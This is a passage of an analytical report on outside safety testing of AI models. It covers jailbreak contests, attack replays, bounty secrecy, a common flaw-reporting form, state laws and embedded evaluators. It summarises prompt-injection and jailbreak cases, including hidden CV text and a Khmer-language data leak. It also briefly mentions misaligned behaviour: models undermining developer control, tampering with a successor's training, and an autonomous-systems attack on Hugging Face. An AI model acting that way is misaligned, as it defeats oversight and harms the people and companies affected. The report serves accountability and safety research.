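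The rates depend on which models the attacks first worked on. Only 44 of the attacks had worked on Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A new model might resist every attack collected from weak models but fall to 60 per cent of those collected from strong ones. Its overall rate would then be 6 per cent if strong models supplied a tenth of the set, and 30 per cent if they supplied half.

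A model is also at a disadvantage if some of the attacks were collected from successful attempts against it. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which uses attacks from a later contest, Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable because that model was in the contest.

Even then, an attack that worked once may fail the next time. Repeating each attack several times would give steadier success rates. In another 2025 challenge, Gray Swan required each attack to succeed in several test cases, so a single lucky run was not enough.

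The most serious weakness of replay is that real attackers change their methods. Anthropic's system card shows how much this can matter. It reports the contest attacks alongside a separate test, in which models using a web browser faced attacks by professional red teamers:

| Claude model | Contest attacks: chance of a success within 15 attempts | Browser attacks: share of attempts that succeeded, without safeguards |
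|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.9% |

Sonnet 5 came last on the contest attacks and first in the browser, while Mythos 5 did well on the contest attacks and badly in the browser. The percentages measure different things, but the models should have ranked similarly on both tests if one could substitute for the other. Almost none of the browser attacks worked on any of the four models with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, so the table describes the models more than the finished product.

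Public attack sets may also be unrepresentative. To avoid helping criminals, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model specialised in cybersecurity, uses this set and warns that it is not a representative sample. The CT0 model took the attacker's intended action in 14 of 89 cases, and a general-purpose Qwen model did so in 7. Both models also took the target action in one harmless control scenario, so the attack is not always the reason a model takes that action.

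Live contests and replays therefore work best together. In a contest, people can invent attacks against models that already resist the known ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, identifies this as the main advantage of contests. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, took another approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testing four models under identical conditions and estimating what a reliable jailbreak of each would cost an attacker. Cost is easier to relate to a real threat than a success rate is, but the estimate depends on the skill of FAR.AI's testers.

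### Who takes part, and what they notice

Most contests attract people who already enjoy breaking software, so opening one to everyone does not produce a cross-section of the public. However, the 2023 DEF CON organisers flew in 220 students from 18 American states, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest in which only 217 of 504 registered players were active. Nearly all the active entrants solved the first task, but only 34 per cent solved the last.

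Such a crowd tends to look for the same thing. Most of the OLMo reports concerned ways around the model's safeguards, even though the model card made many other claims. The participant who asked for legal advice did not need to defeat a safeguard. Some successful entrants to Twitter's contest also had no expertise in machine learning, and entries drew attention to groups that Twitter's own research had not covered, including veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities.

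A broader crowd can also test models in more languages. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) began a regional contest in 2024 because most red teaming had a Western focus, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). People from nine Asian countries looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. In the 2026 contest, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether apps leaked data.

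IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an app in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. A team of English-speaking specialists could have missed this weakness. However, this is one person's experience with one app, and if the participant tried English first, the earlier attempts may have made the Khmer question easier to think of. IMDA plans to publish a full report later in 2026.

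A large crowd can also find nothing if each person makes little effort. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people tried by email to make an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. About 30 would have worked if they had succeeded at the same rate as attacks on Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest, which was 0.5 per cent. The newer model may have been better at resisting attacks, but the emailers also averaged only three attempts each, while Gray Swan's participants averaged 585 and could see the agent's conversation before writing an attack.

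### Did anyone repair the flaws?

There is much less evidence that these contests led to repairs than that they found flaws. Twitter's main change came before its contest, and the clearest change after the OLMo event was to the documentation. McGregor and colleagues predicted that later versions of OLMo and its filter would benefit from the jailbreak reports. Public accounts of the 2023 event mostly describe how often people broke the models, so it is hard to trace any later fix to it.

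Newer models resist old contest attacks better. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. General improvements in training could have caused this drop, so it does not show that Google repaired the reported flaws. Some of the replayed attacks had also first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised its rate.

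Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models in the 2025 contest at their developers' request, so outsiders cannot retest them. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of flaw reports rarely share them with other affected companies, so a flaw that one developer fixes may remain in other companies' systems.

Gray Swan could provide better evidence by replaying the old attacks several times on each named model's successor and giving new participants the same number of attempts to find new attacks. If the old attacks stopped working but people found new ones just as easily, the developer would have blocked the reported attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

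## Who learns of the findings and what they can decide

When a company accepts a report of a flaw, it usually controls who else learns of the flaw. Suppose a researcher in a private bounty finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The other companies could block it, a regulator could ask whether the models should stay on sale, and customers could take more care, but only if someone tells them about it.

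### What bounty participants may say

Everyone who joins Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's published terms, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, including those Anthropic has already fixed, as well as the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use, store, share or publish whatever participants submit.

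OpenAI's biology bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement, but the announcement doesn't include the agreement's terms. So outsiders can't tell whether a participant may discuss a jailbreak after OpenAI has blocked it.

Secrecy about methods is easy to defend because a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on another company's model. Some attacks in Gray Swan's 2026 contest worked on several companies' agents.

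That overlap is also a reason to warn other developers, but Anthropic's terms make this harder. A participant who finds a jailbreak in Claude and suspects that it also works on ChatGPT needs Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI. Anthropic can pass on the warning, but the terms do not require it to. A narrower rule could forbid publication but let participants report confidentially to any developer whose model is at risk.

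### Numbers that reveal no method

Companies could publish how many flaws they confirmed, how severe these were and how long each repair took, without helping anyone repeat an attack. Together, the number of flaws and the repair times show how exposed users are:

average number of open flaws = flaws confirmed per month × average months to repair

If a company confirms two universal jailbreaks a month and takes half a month to block each, an average of one known jailbreak is open at any time. Cutting the repair time to three days lowers the average to 0.2. The true exposure is higher because these averages leave out jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

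A company should publish its longest repair time as well as its average, because the average can hide the worst cases. For example, a company that fixes nine flaws in one day each and a tenth in 141 days has an average of 15 days. Publishing long repair times might encourage attackers to look for the same weakness, but the company could reduce this risk by waiting until it has finished the repairs.

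Counts can also mislead, because a bounty with ten times as many participants will probably find more flaws, and a company that searches hard could look worse than one that barely searches. Publishing the number of attempts or hours alongside the flaws would correct for some of this. Anthropic did so when it compared four generations of its safeguards, which shows that a company can release such figures without releasing the attacks. Somebody outside the company should check the severity ratings, as with Anthropic's draft severity scale.

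### One flaw, many forms

Someone who finds a flaw in several products may have to report it to each company separately. Suppose hidden white text in a CV fools five hiring tools, three built on one developer's model and two on another's. All five vendors and both model developers need to know, but a report to one may not reach the others. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients rarely pass reports on.

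The FLARE-AI study compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. It also drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The eight included security channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so a company's policy of coordinating is weak evidence that a warning will reach its rivals. Anthropic has since reorganised its reporting channels, so the counts may have changed.

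The forms for reporting flaws have between 7 and 53 fields. To report a flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two security bodies, CERT and MITRE, a researcher would have to fill in at least 45 fields (5 + 8 + 4 + 13 + 15), many of which overlap. Yet most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave other details to an open text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version and how the reporter accessed the model, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Only the CERT and Google forms include a question about whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

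Some developers may have no suitable channel for reporting flaws. A July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, listed no bounty for model flaws at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

FLARE-AI is also the name of the common form that Longpre and colleagues propose. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
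- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the normal process and shows the person where to report such material, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but people can fill in up to 30.

The reporter can then download the report or send it to several recipients at once. The form suggests which developers, security agencies and databases to send it to, based on the products named. It produces a file that the recipients' computers can read and sort, and keeps no central copy. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way.

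Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had found themselves, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The form could also expose more companies to the kind of false reports that overwhelmed curl's reviewers. If a false report takes two hours to check and goes to ten companies, they spend 20 hours on it in total. A coordinating body could check each report once before forwarding it, although each company would still have to test its own product.

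The form also does not generate reports for particular regulators, so a company legally required to report an incident would still have to do so separately.

### From a finding to a release decision

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI deliberately retrained it to see how dangerous a criminal could make it. Outside experts reviewed the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that their recommendations changed the final process, and that the company recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

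This record is useful because readers can follow a comment to its result. The reviewers advised on how to measure the risk, but OpenAI still decided whether the risk was acceptable. OpenAI writes that outside testing helps inform its decisions to deploy models, but it describes no release that testers delayed or stopped, and it does not mention bounties.

Anthropic cited bounty results, alongside expert tests, as evidence for Fable 5's safeguards in the model's June 2026 system card. But a bounty affects a release only if a bad result would have changed the decision. A developer could show that it would by publishing a rule beforehand, for example that it will repair any universal jailbreak and repeat the bounty before launch. Without such a rule, a company can treat a bounty that finds no jailbreaks as proof of safety and still treat any jailbreak that is found as a routine repair.

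Fable 5 came off the market because a government that could restrict it learned of the narrower jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported.

### What the new laws ask for

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to describe their outside testing, but does not require them to commission any. A developer must publish a safety framework that covers its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, even if they were hardly involved.

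California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours. California's requirement would not cover most bounty findings, because its definition of an incident mainly covers actual harm and models that deceive their developer outside a test. For example, a volunteer who gets a model to give a dangerous answer and reports it has found a flaw, but has not caused such an incident.

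Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor who could inspect a private bounty's complete records might learn much more than the public can.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to giving companies credit for running bug bounties. This voluntary code, published in 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists bug bounties as an example of how to monitor a model after release. Companies that sign must take the listed examples into account but need not run a bounty. The code also asks them to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as for a model that is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment.

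### What the tools rarely reach

A bounty on a finished product cannot find a danger that arises during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

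A model can also cause harm inside the company that built it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, and an outsider can't test either through a chat window. Apollo Research had an interest in arguing that evaluators need to work inside developers, because it was preparing to become such an "embedded evaluator" itself, but its point about access is sound regardless of who does the testing.

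An EU regulatory sandbox can cover training, but only for a provider that volunteers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

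Harms that build up across society are even harder to find, because each product may pass its test. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, about 10 people will be rejected by all ten (0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent). If all ten use the same hiring system and it ranks the applicants the same way each time, 5,000 people will be rejected by all ten.

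Real employers fall between these extremes. A test at any one employer would show the same rejection rate at either extreme, and a bounty hunter would have no single faulty answer to report. Somebody would have to follow applicants across employers to detect the harm. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that a reporting form should rate harm to individuals separately from harm to society. Separate ratings would help sort such reports, but only after someone had noticed the pattern.

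### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety without helping criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

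The terms differ considerably, even between evaluators at the same company:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
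| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models |

The details of METR's access at Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its team, including whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

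In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

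Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI granted them.

Assessors' conversations with staff are also disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage employees from raising concerns that managers would rather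 not hear.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo may publish something it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that comes only from its employees.

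Both companies say that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Evaluators can still describe their working conditions in a standard way, and Transluce will do so using AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum publishes.

Money could also affect independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but does not pay it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may find it harder than a nonprofit would to publish a result that damages confidence in the industry.

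### Conclusions without the evidence

The new publication terms are better than some earlier ones. The sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and made even the terms of the agreement confidential. Apollo and Transluce are now allowed to explain their working conditions and how redactions affected their conclusions.

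When reviewers get more access, the company also has more to redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had relied only on the company's internal risk report.

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on much deeper access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

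METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Transluce will have access to at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, which a bounty cannot reach, but its public report will have to leave these models out. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

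In November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, refused because the missing material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a reason to withhold material from the public doesn't justify withholding it from a committee. This is a strong argument if the committee can keep the document secure, since Anthropic's stated concern is that competitors would benefit. A second reader could also make a real difference because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to weigh it.
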